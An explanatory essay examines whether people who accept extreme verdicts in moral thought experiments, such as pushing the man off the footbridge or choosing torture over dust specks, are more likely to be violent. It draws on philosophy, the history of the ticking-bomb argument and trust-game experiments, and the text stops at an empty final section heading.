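# Do extreme verdicts in moral thought experiments predict violent behaviour?

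## The thought experiments and what it means to accept one

A moral thought experiment is a short invented story that ends in a choice, usually between two bad outcomes. Philosophers use them to test ethical theories. Psychologists put them in questionnaires because differences in the answers, both between people and between stories, reveal how people reason about harm. Some of the answers sound alarming. Many people say it is right to kill one person to save five. A smaller number say that one person being tortured for fifty years would be a better outcome than a vast number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye.

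People who hear such an answer may wonder whether the person giving it is more likely than others to hurt somebody. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which people who endorsed sacrificing one for many struck others as less trustworthy and less attractive as social partners. Those experiments measured impressions rather than behaviour, so they don't show whether the distrust is deserved.

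### Killing one to save five

Most of the research uses the trolley problem. The philosopher Philippa Foot proposed it in 1967 to examine when it is permissible to sacrifice a person, and Judith Thomson later added variations, according to *Early ethics*, a study of moral intuition in preschool children. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge version, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track beside a large man and can save the five only by pushing him to his death in the trolley's path, where his body will stop it.

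In both stories one person dies and five are saved, but the cases differ in two ways. In the switch case the death is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. In the footbridge case the man's death is the means, since only his body can stop the trolley. Pushing him also takes personal force, which pulling a lever does not. A less famous version, the loop, separates these differences. The bystander diverts the trolley towards one worker whose body stops it before it can reach the five, so the victim is a means although nobody pushes him.

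In the transplant case, a surgeon has five patients who will each die without a new organ, and a healthy visitor whose organs would suit all of them. The surgeon could kill the visitor to save the five. As in the trolley case, one person would die instead of five, yet many people who would readily pull the lever recoil from killing the visitor.

Stories like these, in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to several others, are called sacrificial dilemmas, and ethical theories disagree about them. Consequentialism judges acts only by their outcomes. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that counts everyone's welfare equally and adds it up, so the best act is the one with the largest total. (Other consequentialists give extra weight to the people who are worst off.) Deontological theories hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they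 lead to better outcomes. A utilitarian who takes the stories exactly as told will pull the lever, push the man and operate on the visitor, though one thinking about a real hospital would also count the harm done when patients become afraid of surgeons. A deontologist may well pull the lever too, reasoning that the one death is only a side effect, but refuse to push the man or operate on the visitor.

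An answer therefore does not show that a person holds a particular moral theory. The answer that favours the smaller total harm is usually called the utilitarian verdict whatever a person's reasons for giving it, and those reasons can differ widely.

### Torture versus dust specks

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer whose essays became the core of the online forum LessWrong, asked his readers to choose between one person enduring fifty years of horrible torture and 3^^^3 people each getting a dust speck in the eye, a slight irritation that lasts a fraction of a second. Neither event would happen to the reader. The torture verdict is that the torture is preferable. Some readers objected that a speck might cause a car crash, but Yudkowsky replied that he had excluded such distant consequences.

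The number uses Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow step, so 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 layers, each of them a 3. A tower of just four layers has about 3.6 trillion digits when written out, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

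The quickest way to reach the torture verdict is to multiply. *How bad is the torture option?*, a short calculation on LessWrong, supposes that a brain has ten moments of awareness a second and that a moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a dust speck. Fifty years contain about 16 billion such moments (the calculation gives one and a half billion because it omits the factor of ten), so the torture is as bad as roughly eight thousand trillion specks. These inputs are all guesses, but changing them would not change the verdict, since 3^^^3 specks would still outweigh the torture if it were a trillion times worse. The argument does depend on assuming that harms to different people add up, which many opponents of the torture verdict deny.

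A step-by-step argument tries to reach the same conclusion without assuming it. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives a version in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. It starts with one person in agony in water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit. It would surely be worse for 100 people to suffer the same at 199.99 degrees, and worse again for 10,000 people to suffer it at 199.98. Each step multiplies the victims by 100 and cools the water by too little for anyone to feel. After 9,000 steps the water is at 110 degrees, the temperature of a rather hot bath, and the number of bathers is 1 followed by 18,000 zeros. If every step made things worse, then that many mildly uncomfortable people is worse than one person in agony. The same kind of chain leads down to dust specks, and it requires an enormous number of people, but far fewer than 3^^^3.

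The argument has two premises:

- **Replacement:** making a pain very slightly milder while spreading it to vastly more people makes things worse.
- **Transitivity:** "worse than" carries over from one link of a chain to the next. If losing a leg is worse than losing a finger, and losing a finger is worse than a bruise, then losing a leg is worse than a bruise.

Anyone who prefers the dust specks has to give up one of them. Giving up transitivity is awkward because a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny for each swap to a preferred item, and after three swaps would have the original item and three cents less.

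Replacement looks easier to reject, because a critic can say that pain changes in kind somewhere on the way down. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog said that perhaps a trillion irritations never amount to agony, just as a trillion radio waves will never knock an electron loose the way a single gamma ray can. But the change has to happen somewhere, so for some pair of temperatures a hundredth of a degree apart, one person's pain at the higher temperature would have to outweigh the pain of any number of people at the lower.

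*How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (Luptakova and Voorhoeve, 2023) describes a view that needs no such fixed point. On this view, a person's claim to help counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Many cases of paraplegia can then outweigh one death, but no number of cases of toenail fungus can. In the hot water case, however, this view conflicts with the other premise, transitivity. Neighbouring temperatures are close enough for the numbers to count, so each step is for the worse. But the first and last temperatures are too far apart for the numbers to count, so the end of the chain is not worse than the beginning.

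*Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012), a philosophy blog post, discusses a different argument for adding up small harms, from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose we ought always to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. If a million people take turns at being the one, each gains a year, which is 525,600 minutes, but misses out on 999,999 minutes, so everybody ends up about eleven months worse off. Someone who chooses the dust specks can fairly answer that Yudkowsky's choice comes only once and that the harm in Parfit's case comes from the repetition. But anyone who gives this answer concedes that small harms to many people do add up.

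This doesn't prove the torture verdict, but it does explain why some people who are not utilitarians accept it. Bentham's Bulldog names three philosophers without utilitarian sympathies who do: Michael Huemer, Dustin Crummett and Philip Swenson. Their position is consistent, because Replacement and Transitivity are claims about which of two states of affairs is worse, and someone who believes both can still believe that nobody may torture an innocent person.

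### How many people give each verdict

Awad and colleagues collected about 70,000 people's answers to the trolley cases through the Moral Machine, a website known for its dilemmas about self-driving cars. Across 42 countries, an average of 81 per cent chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. The three cases ranked in the same order in every country, but the percentages varied a good deal, and people in China and Japan were among the least willing to sacrifice. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are a rough guide to what whole populations think.

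*Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, gives similar figures for earlier samples, with about four-fifths accepting pulling the lever in the switch case and about half accepting the push in the footbridge case. The footbridge figure varies more. In the older work that *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* summarises, only a minority said they would push. Even so, the utilitarian verdict is the usual answer in the switch case and is not unusual in the footbridge case.

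The torture verdict is rarer, even among people who have met the arguments for it. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) reports that in LessWrong's survey of its readers, 36.8 per cent chose the dust specks and 22.1 per cent chose the torture. Another 19 per cent were not sure, and most of the rest gave no answer. Of those who picked a side, three in eight picked torture. These readers were an unusually sympathetic audience, since 735 of them called themselves consequentialists. Even if all 261 respondents who chose torture were consequentialists, nearly two-thirds of the consequentialists did not choose it.

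The closest evidence about the general public comes from health care. Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked a representative British sample of 389 people to choose between funding a cure for a fatal illness and funding a cure for either paraplegia or a mildly uncomfortable nail disease. To the researchers' surprise, 44 per cent did not consistently put the more serious condition first even when the two groups of patients were the same size. Of the rest, only a fifth gave answers implying that enough cases of a minor ailment could outweigh deaths. More than half gave answers implying that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh deaths but that no number of cases of nail disease could. If the public treats dust specks as it treats nail disease, the torture verdict is a minority view by a wide margin.

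### What "accepting" can mean

These percentages do not all measure the same thing, because researchers word the question differently and people can accept a verdict in at least four senses.

Accepting an extreme verdict can mean judging the act **permissible**. Young people in *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* judged whether pulling the lever, or pushing the man, was "morally acceptable". Someone who says yes can also think it permissible to do nothing.

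A stronger sense of acceptance is judging the act **required**, so that doing nothing would be wrong. Far fewer people may go that far. Kelman and Kreps (2014), in *Playing with Trolleys*, found that when the choice is only about whom to rescue, people regard saving the greater number as plainly permissible and often desirable, but rarely as mandatory. Awad and colleagues asked what the man at the lever "should" do and had participants choose between two pictures. Participants who thought both courses permissible still had to click on one, so a click doesn't show whether someone saw a duty or merely a better option.

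Accepting can also be a **prediction** about oneself, such as "I would pull the lever." The prediction may not match the person's moral judgement. Someone may think pushing is right but doubt they could do it, or think it wrong but suspect they would do it in a panic.

Finally, a person may have the **disposition** to push, meaning that they would do so on a real bridge above a real trolley. Questionnaires can measure this only indirectly, and experiments in which participants believe their choice has a real victim come closer. For anyone worried about violence, the disposition matters more than the judgement, but most of the figures above concern judgements.

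The torture verdict is less closely tied to conduct than the trolley verdicts are. In the footbridge case, somebody has to physically push a man. Yudkowsky's reader chooses between two states of affairs, and nobody in the story is assigned to carry out the torture. In a follow-up essay, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008), Yudkowsky made a related distinction between questions about where we should go and questions about how we should get there. He accepted that two separate occurrences of a harm are exactly twice as bad as one, which is most of what the torture verdict needs. He rejected the claim that virtuous actions always correspond to maximising expected utility (roughly, the total good one can expect to result). The separation is not complete, however, because at the end of the same essay he called himself a utilitarian, at least when something far more important than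 his own feelings is at stake.

### Correlations and odds ratios

Studies that connect verdicts with character or conduct mostly report their results in one of two forms. One is a correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Suppose that half of a group accepts pushing the man and half rejects it, and that half scores high on a callousness questionnaire and half scores low. A correlation of 0.2 would then mean that 60 per cent of the accepters score high, against 40 per cent of the rejecters, which is a real difference but a poor basis for judging any one person.

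Correlations between country averages can be much larger, but they do not carry over to individuals. Awad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 across 23 countries between average acceptance in the switch case and relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society form new relationships.

An odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups. If 10 of 100 people who accept the push got into a fight last year, and 5 of 100 who reject it did, the odds are 10 to 90 in the first group and 5 to 95 in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.1. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio would still be about 2 if only 10 in 100,000 of the first group and 5 in 100,000 of the second had fought, although almost nobody in either group would have.

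## The case that an extreme verdict is a warning sign

Some philosophers think that people are right to be wary of anyone who would sacrifice an innocent person, even in a story. Some of them are judging the character of whoever gives that verdict, rather than predicting that he or she will hurt somebody. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made the most famous accusation in 1958.

### Anscombe and the corrupt mind

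Two years earlier, Anscombe had protested against Oxford's decision to give an honorary degree to President Harry Truman, who had authorised the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She considered Truman a murderer because "choosing to kill the innocent as a means to your ends ..." (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*). In *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, Stuchlik (2024) finds the same concern in Anscombe's essay "Modern Moral Philosophy", where she accused Oxford's moral philosophers of being prepared to approve of murder.

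Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy" gave consequentialism its name. She objected that consequentialists rule out no kind of act until they have estimated its results. Her example was having a court convict and execute a man known to be innocent. She thought this unjust whatever its results, and refused to debate anyone who thought, in advance, that it might be right: "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind."

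The words "in advance" matter because Anscombe added in a footnote that a person who has the same thought in the middle of a real crisis is merely "a normally tempted human being". If a foreign power threatens a hydrogen bomb war unless a government executes an innocent man, an official who wavers is under terrible pressure. A philosopher who decides at leisure that the execution might be right has no such excuse. This distinction makes sense as a judgement of character, but it is an odd guide to danger, since the official is the one who may be about to kill somebody.

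Her charge covers only some utilitarian verdicts. She insisted on the difference between what people intend and what they foresee, so it applies to someone who would push the man off the footbridge or cut up the hospital visitor, but not clearly to someone who would pull the lever. The torture verdict is harder to classify because it only ranks two outcomes.

Anscombe also had no doubt that making hypothetical decisions to do something bad predisposes people to consent to similar acts, or to praise those who commit them, so long as their crowd does too. She thought this would happen even without the desperate circumstances of the story. She gave no evidence, but the claim could be tested. It concerns bystanders, since she suggested that students who discussed executing the innocent would be readier to applaud killing by others, not that they would kill.

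### Acts that a decent person would not consider

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, put a related objection in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). He thought that some people regard certain acts as unthinkable and do not even treat them as options. For such a person, some imaginable situations are so monstrous that moral reasoning cannot give an answer, and trying to work out what one would do in them is insane or at best frivolous. A consequentialist cannot take this attitude, because however terrible the options are, one of them will be at least as good as the rest. Williams remarked that a consequentialist would even have something to say about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one.

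Suppose two guests are each alone in a room with their host's wallet. One never thinks of taking it. The other considers what the money could do elsewhere, weighs that against the host's distress and the chance of being caught, and decides to leave it. Both have behaved well, but the second guest's honesty depends on a calculation, and people get calculations wrong, especially when they stand to gain. On this view, a utilitarian verdict is worrying because it reveals a person who treats killing as one more thing to calculate about.

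Williams's best-known example, however, makes it harder to use a verdict as a test. Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to release the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot. He objected that utilitarians find the answer obvious and ignore the fact that Jim would be the one doing the killing. So a person can give the utilitarian verdict and still feel everything Williams wanted a decent person to feel.

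In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that people condemn others merely for thinking about certain choices. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other things the hospital needed. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off because it sets something sacred, a child's life, against money. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the boy. Other participants read a version in which he had to choose between the boy and another sick child, and they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time.

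Most sacrificial dilemmas resemble the second version, since they set lives against lives. The torture verdict looks more like a taboo trade-off because it weighs a person's agony against an itch in the eye, which may be why it sounds so much worse than pulling a lever. But Tetlock's experiments study the people who condemn such trade-offs. They do not show that the administrator who hesitates is a worse person, and hospitals need somebody to think about what a transplant costs.

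### The ticking bomb

Critics of the ticking-bomb thought experiment say it has already done the kind of harm Anscombe feared. In this case, the police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb that will kill many people, and only torture will make him say where it is. Many people find the torture easier to accept than the death of the man on the footbridge, because the terrorist is guilty.

*In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture* (Mayerfeld, 2008) gives three examples of governments or their forces using the story to defend real torture. The French army used it in the Algerian War of Independence, Israeli security forces in the Occupied Territories, and it was the United States' main justification for torture in the "War on Terror".

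Mayerfeld argues that what happened in each place looked very little like the story. Much of the evidence on Algeria comes from Darius Rejali's book *Torture and Democracy*. Rejali found no rank-and-file French soldier who described personally extracting information that stopped a bomb from going off. By his conservative estimate, the French tortured at least fifteen innocent people in the Battle of Algiers for every operative of the FLN, the independence movement they were fighting.

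The Israeli evidence is a 2007 report by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel on eight Palestinians whom the security forces had tortured. In five cases the government answered the committee's complaint with the same paragraph about an attack expected "in the very near future". Prosecutors later charged four of those five prisoners, but none with planning a violent attack that was still to come when the police arrested them. In the American example, CIA agents or their Egyptian partners tortured Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi until he said that Saddam Hussein had trained Al Qaeda to use weapons of mass destruction. He later retracted the statement, which Bush administration officials had used to argue for invading Iraq.

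Mayerfeld attributes the gap to the story giving its hearers knowledge that interrogators never have. The hearers know that the prisoner planted the bomb and can say where it is, and that torture will make him tell the truth in time. Real interrogators only suspect these things. They also need training, superiors and an organisation, and an organisation set up to torture in one sort of case will soon torture in others. Mayerfeld adds a worry close to Anscombe's, that torture becomes a little less unthinkable each time people ask whether it would be right in some new situation.

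The historical examples show that governments found the story useful, but they are weaker evidence that it caused the torture. Mayerfeld reports Rejali's view that a deeper impulse, "born from fear and satisfied by pain", lies beneath the official appeal to information, and that this is one reason governments do not learn from torture's failures. Officials with that motive might well have found another excuse. Mayerfeld's claim that the argument has persuaded much of the public is plausible, but he does not compare people who accept the story with people who reject it, or measure the desensitisation he fears.

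The philosopher Fritz Allhoff had already answered part of this criticism in *A Defense of Torture* (2005), which argues that the case gives conditions that would be *sufficient* to justify torture, not necessary ones. Accepting torture when everything is certain therefore leaves the less certain cases open, and Allhoff writes that the intuition alone does not justify the "stress and duress" tactics in use at Guantánamo. Whether real torture is ever justified would depend on what it achieves, which he does not claim to know.

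But Allhoff also uses the story to argue against Kant's moral theory, which he says must be false because it would forbid the torture when most moral theories would allow it. He says that rejecting such theories "paves the way" for justifying torture in the real world, and he suspects that some real cases are justified. His defence therefore answers the charge that anyone who accepts the story must approve of Guantánamo, but it does little against the weaker charge that accepting the story removes an obstacle to justifying real torture, because he intends the story to do that.

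Others accept torture in the thought experiment but oppose it in practice. Mayerfeld discusses the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who believes that torturing the bomber could in principle be permissible or even required. McMahan still supports an absolute legal ban because he thinks governments cannot authorise torture in such cases without causing more of it elsewhere.

### How far people trust those who would sacrifice

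If ordinary people share the philosophers' suspicion, it should affect how they treat someone who gives a utilitarian verdict. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tested this in online experiments with American participants.

In the simplest experiment, 195 people read two answers to the footbridge dilemma that they believed other participants had given. One was that the bystander should push the man, because saving five lives is better than saving one. The other was that he should not, because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Participants rated the person who opposed pushing as clearly more moral and more trustworthy.

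Ratings have no consequences for the people who give them, so the researchers also used a trust game. One player has a small sum, here up to 30 cents, and may send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to give back. The amount a player sends therefore indicates how much they trust the partner. In one version, 144 people played for real money, each with a single partner whose answer to the footbridge dilemma they had seen. They sent 59 per cent of their money to a partner who had refused to push and 40 per cent to one who had accepted pushing.

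The researchers then changed the dilemma. In the trapdoor version, the bystander drops the man onto the track by flipping a switch, without touching him. In another story, a wounded soldier caught in an enemy trap begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death. The commander can prevent this only by killing him.

| Dilemma | Participants | Share of money sent to a partner who rejected the killing | Share sent to a partner who accepted it |
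|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Wounded soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

The small difference in the switch case could easily be chance. In a larger experiment with 740 people, 70 per cent of those who read the footbridge dilemma wanted to play with the partner who had refused to sacrifice, while 64 per cent of those who read the switch dilemma wanted the partner who had accepted the sacrifice. The soldier experiment also shows that people do not distrust everyone who endorses a killing. In a follow-up with 454 people, the researchers varied what the soldier asked for, and participants gave more money to partners whose answer respected his wishes.

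So the distrust falls mostly on people who would use somebody as a means without consent, rather than on everyone who counts lives. This is close to where Anscombe drew her line. Another result slightly resembles Williams's view. In an experiment with 292 people, participants thought better of a partner who endorsed pushing if that partner had found the decision very difficult rather than very easy, but they did not send that partner significantly more money.

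The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the distrust in a conversation with Molly Crockett, one of the three researchers, published by Edge as *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*. He said that if he is a consequentialist, you can't trust him, because in some circumstances he might decide to break the rule in his dealings with you, which is the risk the host faces in the wallet example.

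Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets replicated the basic finding in *Trust, trolleys and social dilemmas* (2017), according to *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett et al. (2018) separated two parts of utilitarianism, instrumental harm (willingness to harm some people for the greater good) and impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone's welfare, including strangers). In four studies with 2,086 people, participants clearly preferred partners who rejected instrumental harm. Their preference against impartial beneficence was weaker, and it appeared when they were choosing a friend or a spouse but not a political leader.

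A later study gives more reason to doubt that the distrust reveals anything wrong with the people distrusted. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) wrote many versions of a single dilemma, varying features such as whether the harm was fatal, whether it required an action, and how many people it would save. Each participant played eight trust games with partners who had supposedly answered these versions, and also gave their own answers. The features of the dilemma had some effect on trust, but the participants' own views had a much larger one. Both deontologists and utilitarians placed more trust in partners who shared their view.

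This differs from the 2016 results, in which participants who would push the man themselves mostly had no preference for a partner who agreed with them. In the 2023 study, the researchers excluded about a third of their 1,400 participants, most of them for failing a comprehension question that may have been confusing, though they report that including everyone would not have changed their conclusions. In a pilot study, the usual pattern reversed when the choice was whether to flood a small town to save a larger one. People placed more trust in someone who would do it than in someone who would not. If people mainly distrust those who disagree with them, the low trust in people who would push the man partly reflects how many people think pushing is wrong.

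None of these experiments asked whether the distrust is accurate, a question that Everett and colleagues left open in 2016.

In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) told some participants how a partner had answered the trapdoor dilemma, then had them decide whether to trust that partner with money, as in the earlier work. They also had people answer the dilemma themselves and measured how they handled somebody else's money. In the trust game, a player could pass on 20 cents, which became 60, and the partner chose how much of the 60 to return. In a second game, used to measure generosity, people could share 20 cents with a stranger or keep it.

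Participants expected people who rejected the sacrifice to be more trustworthy with strangers' money and more generous than people who would have opened the trapdoor, but they were neither.

This is the most direct test of the suspicion among these studies, and the results went against it. But returning a few cents to an anonymous stranger is very different from refraining from violence. The first study aimed for only about a hundred people in each group, too few to rule out a small difference. The participants were ordinary survey-takers, so the results are weak evidence about any rare person who might take a thought experiment as permission to kill.

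### What should be true if the worry is right

The worry can be tested. If a utilitarian verdict reflects a weaker barrier against harming people, those who accept pushing the man should behave worse in ordinary life than those who refuse. For instance, they should get into more fights, or cheat and steal more often.

Ordinary life also offers chances to sacrifice people for a good cause. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan reproduced on Econlib in 2019, the philosopher Dan Moller imagines a kindly grandmother who keeps tens of thousands of dollars under her mattress. A small nudge would probably kill her, nobody would ever know, and the money could save many lives. Moller argues that utilitarians hardly ever urge anyone to do this, and he takes that as a sign that they cannot live by their theory. Anyone who thinks the verdict is a warning sign has to expect at least some utilitarians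 to try it.

If extreme verdicts are a warning sign, people's verdicts should also match what they do when they believe a real person will be hurt. If people who say they would sacrifice one for many don't do so in that situation, or if those who say they would refuse do it just as often, then the verdict is a poor guide to behaviour. People who have committed serious violence should also give utilitarian verdicts more often than otherwise similar people who have not. Such a difference would still leave open whether the verdict itself matters or only the callousness that leads some people to it.

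Anscombe and Mayerfeld worry more about what people will tolerate than about what they will do themselves, so their version of the argument needs a different kind of evidence. It predicts that people who accept the ticking-bomb story will be more willing to support the torture of suspects about whom the police know very little, and that discussing the story will make them more willing than they were before, even if they are never violent themselves.

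## The case that accepting the verdict does not make a person dangerous

Dan Moller took utilitarians' failure to nudge rich grandmothers as a sign that they cannot live by their theory. Utilitarians have another explanation. They say that somebody who gives the utilitarian verdict in every story still has good reason never to harm an innocent person in real life. The argument goes like this:

1. A verdict on a thought experiment applies to the case exactly as told. The bystander on the footbridge knows that the trolley will kill the five workers, that the man's body will stop it, that nothing else can save them, and that the push will have no other effects worth counting.
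2. People in real emergencies know none of this. A real bystander would have to guess whether one body can stop a trolley, whether the workers will jump clear, and what will happen afterwards to everyone who hears about it.
3. A person can therefore think that pushing is right in the story and refuse ever to act on that kind of reasoning, without any contradiction.

Jeff McMahan accepts that torture can be justified in principle but wants the law to ban it absolutely. This separation of principle from practice fits even better with the verdict that one person should be tortured to spare 3^^^3 people a dust speck in the eye, since nobody will ever face a choice affecting that many people.

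However, uncertainty alone is no reason to hold back, because surgeons and firefighters act on uncertain beliefs every day. The argument also requires that people who believe killing an innocent person will do more good than harm are almost always mistaken.

### How often the belief would be wrong

Suppose someone believes that killing one innocent person will save five. If the belief were certain to be true, the killing would leave four more people alive than doing nothing. But suppose only 1 in 100 people who reach this belief are right. If 1,000 of them act on it, they kill 1,000 people and save 50, because only ten of the killings save anyone. The belief would have to be right one time in five for the killings to save as many people as they kill.

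The figure of 1 in 100 is made up, but sensible people could easily do that badly. Suppose that killing somebody really would save five in only one of 100,000 tense situations, and that people wrongly see a need to kill in only 1 of every 1,000. They will be wrong about 100 times and right once, because real opportunities are so rare. French interrogators in Algiers faced the easier question of whether a prisoner belonged to the FLN at all, yet Darius Rejali estimates that at most one in sixteen of the people they tortured did.

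Feeling sure does not help, because the 99 people who are wrong may feel exactly as sure as the one who is right. What matters is how often people in that state of mind are right.

### Judging acts and making decisions

Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if it results in at least as much overall well-being as anything else the person could have done. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, explains that the view's defenders treat this as a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes acts right. They do not recommend it as a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding what to do. Similarly, the point of going to bed is to fall asleep, but trying hard to fall asleep is a poor way to do it.

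On this view, the best decision procedure for a person is the one that would produce the most well-being if that person had and used it. Eggleston thinks that for most people it is probably close to ordinary morality, with its emphasis on honesty, promises and loyalty to friends. Philosophers use the name naive utilitarianism for the opposite approach of adding up an act's obvious consequences and going ahead if the total is positive.

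The distinction is much older than these labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that moral rules exist for the good of mankind but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule." In 1861 John Stuart Mill considered the complaint that nobody has time to work out the consequences of every act. He replied that people had always been "learning by experience the tendencies of actions," so nobody needs to work out afresh whether murder tends to make things worse.

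Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, cites Mill's "secondary principles", Henry Sidgwick and R. M. Hare as classic sources for the idea that utilitarians should usually rely on familiar moral rules. Sidgwick thought that even act utilitarians should regularly think in terms of common-sense morality. Hare distinguished an intuitive level of moral thinking, at which people follow the fairly simple principles they learned growing up, from a critical level, at which someone with time and good information works out which principles people should have and what to do when they conflict. A trolley story is an exercise in critical thinking because its facts are settled and there is no hurry, whereas a person on a real bridge should be thinking intuitively.

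Peter Railton extended the distinction to motives. His "sophisticated" consequentialist accepts that consequences make acts right, but has whatever motives and habits of thought lead to the best results. These may include caring about a friend for the friend's own sake, without thinking about the general welfare.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie listed six reasons why utilitarians do not want people to calculate case by case. People usually lack both the time and the information. Their own interests and affections distort their judgement, and weakness of will may stop them from doing what they have worked out. Even a correct decision can become a precedent for wrong ones that look like it. A practical morality also must not ask for so much that nobody comes close to meeting it. For a person thinking about killing somebody, distorted judgement and bad precedent seem the most important reasons.

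Hooker adds that if people knew others would rob or hurt them after convincing themselves that this was for the best, they would devote a great deal to protecting themselves and would hardly dare to cooperate. For a utilitarian, this fear, which Daniel Kahneman described, is one of the bad consequences of being a person who decides by calculating consequences. Hooker reports that virtually all consequentialists accept a decision procedure with rules against attacking people, stealing, breaking promises and lying.

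He also compares a procedure that produces 990 perfect acts and ten disasters with one that produces 1,000 acts, all slightly short of the best. The second may well do more good. A person who never considers killing for the greater good may miss a rare chance to help, but avoids the disasters.

How firmly people hold these rules matters. Eggleston contrasts them with the guidelines about colour and firmness a shopper might use to find the most delicious tomato. The shopper has no reason to stick to the guidelines after finding a better tomato that doesn't fit them. Someone who refrained from killing only because it usually turns out badly would be like the shopper. Eggleston's ideal person cares about honesty and promises for their own sake, and feels guilty at the thought of setting them aside even when convinced that doing so would produce more well-being.

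Critics object that none of this changes which acts the theory counts as right. *The Rights Objection*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, grants the point. On its account, the norm against murder is correct in the vast majority of cases but can fail in very exceptional ones, although the moral code that utilitarians recommend to the public may still include a right not to be killed. This would not have satisfied Elizabeth Anscombe, who objected to anyone's even thinking in advance that such a killing might be right. But the objection matters much less if the question is only whether utilitarians are dangerous, provided that they really do live by the code.

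### Yudkowsky's corrupted hardware

Eliezer Yudkowsky made his own version of the argument in October 2008, a year after he posed the choice between torture and dust specks. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* argues that people tend to believe sincerely that they would rule better than the corrupt people in charge, then use power for their own benefit once they have it, because ancestors who did this left more descendants. Yudkowsky calls this running on corrupted hardware. If so, a person's feeling that seizing power would be noble is weak evidence that it would do any good.

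His remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it *would* be good for the tribe. He chose this stronger wording over "even when it *seems* good" because people would answer that in their case it really is good. He proposed a similar rule against murder.

Yudkowsky then imagined a philosopher presenting the footbridge story to someone who keeps a rule against killing one person to save five. That person could reply that no human can have the knowledge the story requires, but that the sacrifice would be right in a society of artificial minds that power did not tend to corrupt. Yudkowsky thought this reply was a dodge, since the world does force hard choices on people, but he accepted most of it. He kept the rule because he was human, but he did not regard it as true in itself or think it would bind minds that made well-calibrated estimates.

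Yudkowsky also imagined minds with the opposite bias, which greatly overestimate the harm they do to others. They would need a rule that the ends do *not* prohibit the means, because without it they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. On this account, moral rules correct for a known error, so minds with a different error would need different rules.

The essay includes no data on how often people who seize power for the common good go on to abuse it. Its argument also fits some wrongs better than others. A coup or a theft benefits the person who carries it out, which is an obvious reason to distrust that person's judgement. Someone who pushes a stranger off a bridge gains nothing obvious from it and may go to prison.

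*Ethical Injunctions*, which Yudkowsky published six days later, covers such cases better. It defends rules against doing certain things even when they seem right. For example, he says nobody should ever murder an innocent person who has helped them, because anyone who thinks such a murder is right is far more likely to be mistaken. This applies even if the murderer has nothing to gain. Besides self-serving bias, he cites actions that usually turn out well but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. He compares breaking such a rule to buying a lottery ticket. Some ticket will win, but nobody can know which one, so the existence of a winner doesn't justify buying any ticket.

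Yudkowsky gave several reasons to doubt that a person who knows about these problems can allow for them and redo the calculation. Reasoning about one's own bias may itself be biased. His own "naive, idealistic ethical inhibitions" had protected him from mistakes he didn't know he was making. He also noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always argue for laxer rules. This last observation is anecdotal, but it is a useful test, because people who were honestly correcting their rules would sometimes conclude that the rules should be stricter.

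### Whether utilitarians are more scrupulous than other people

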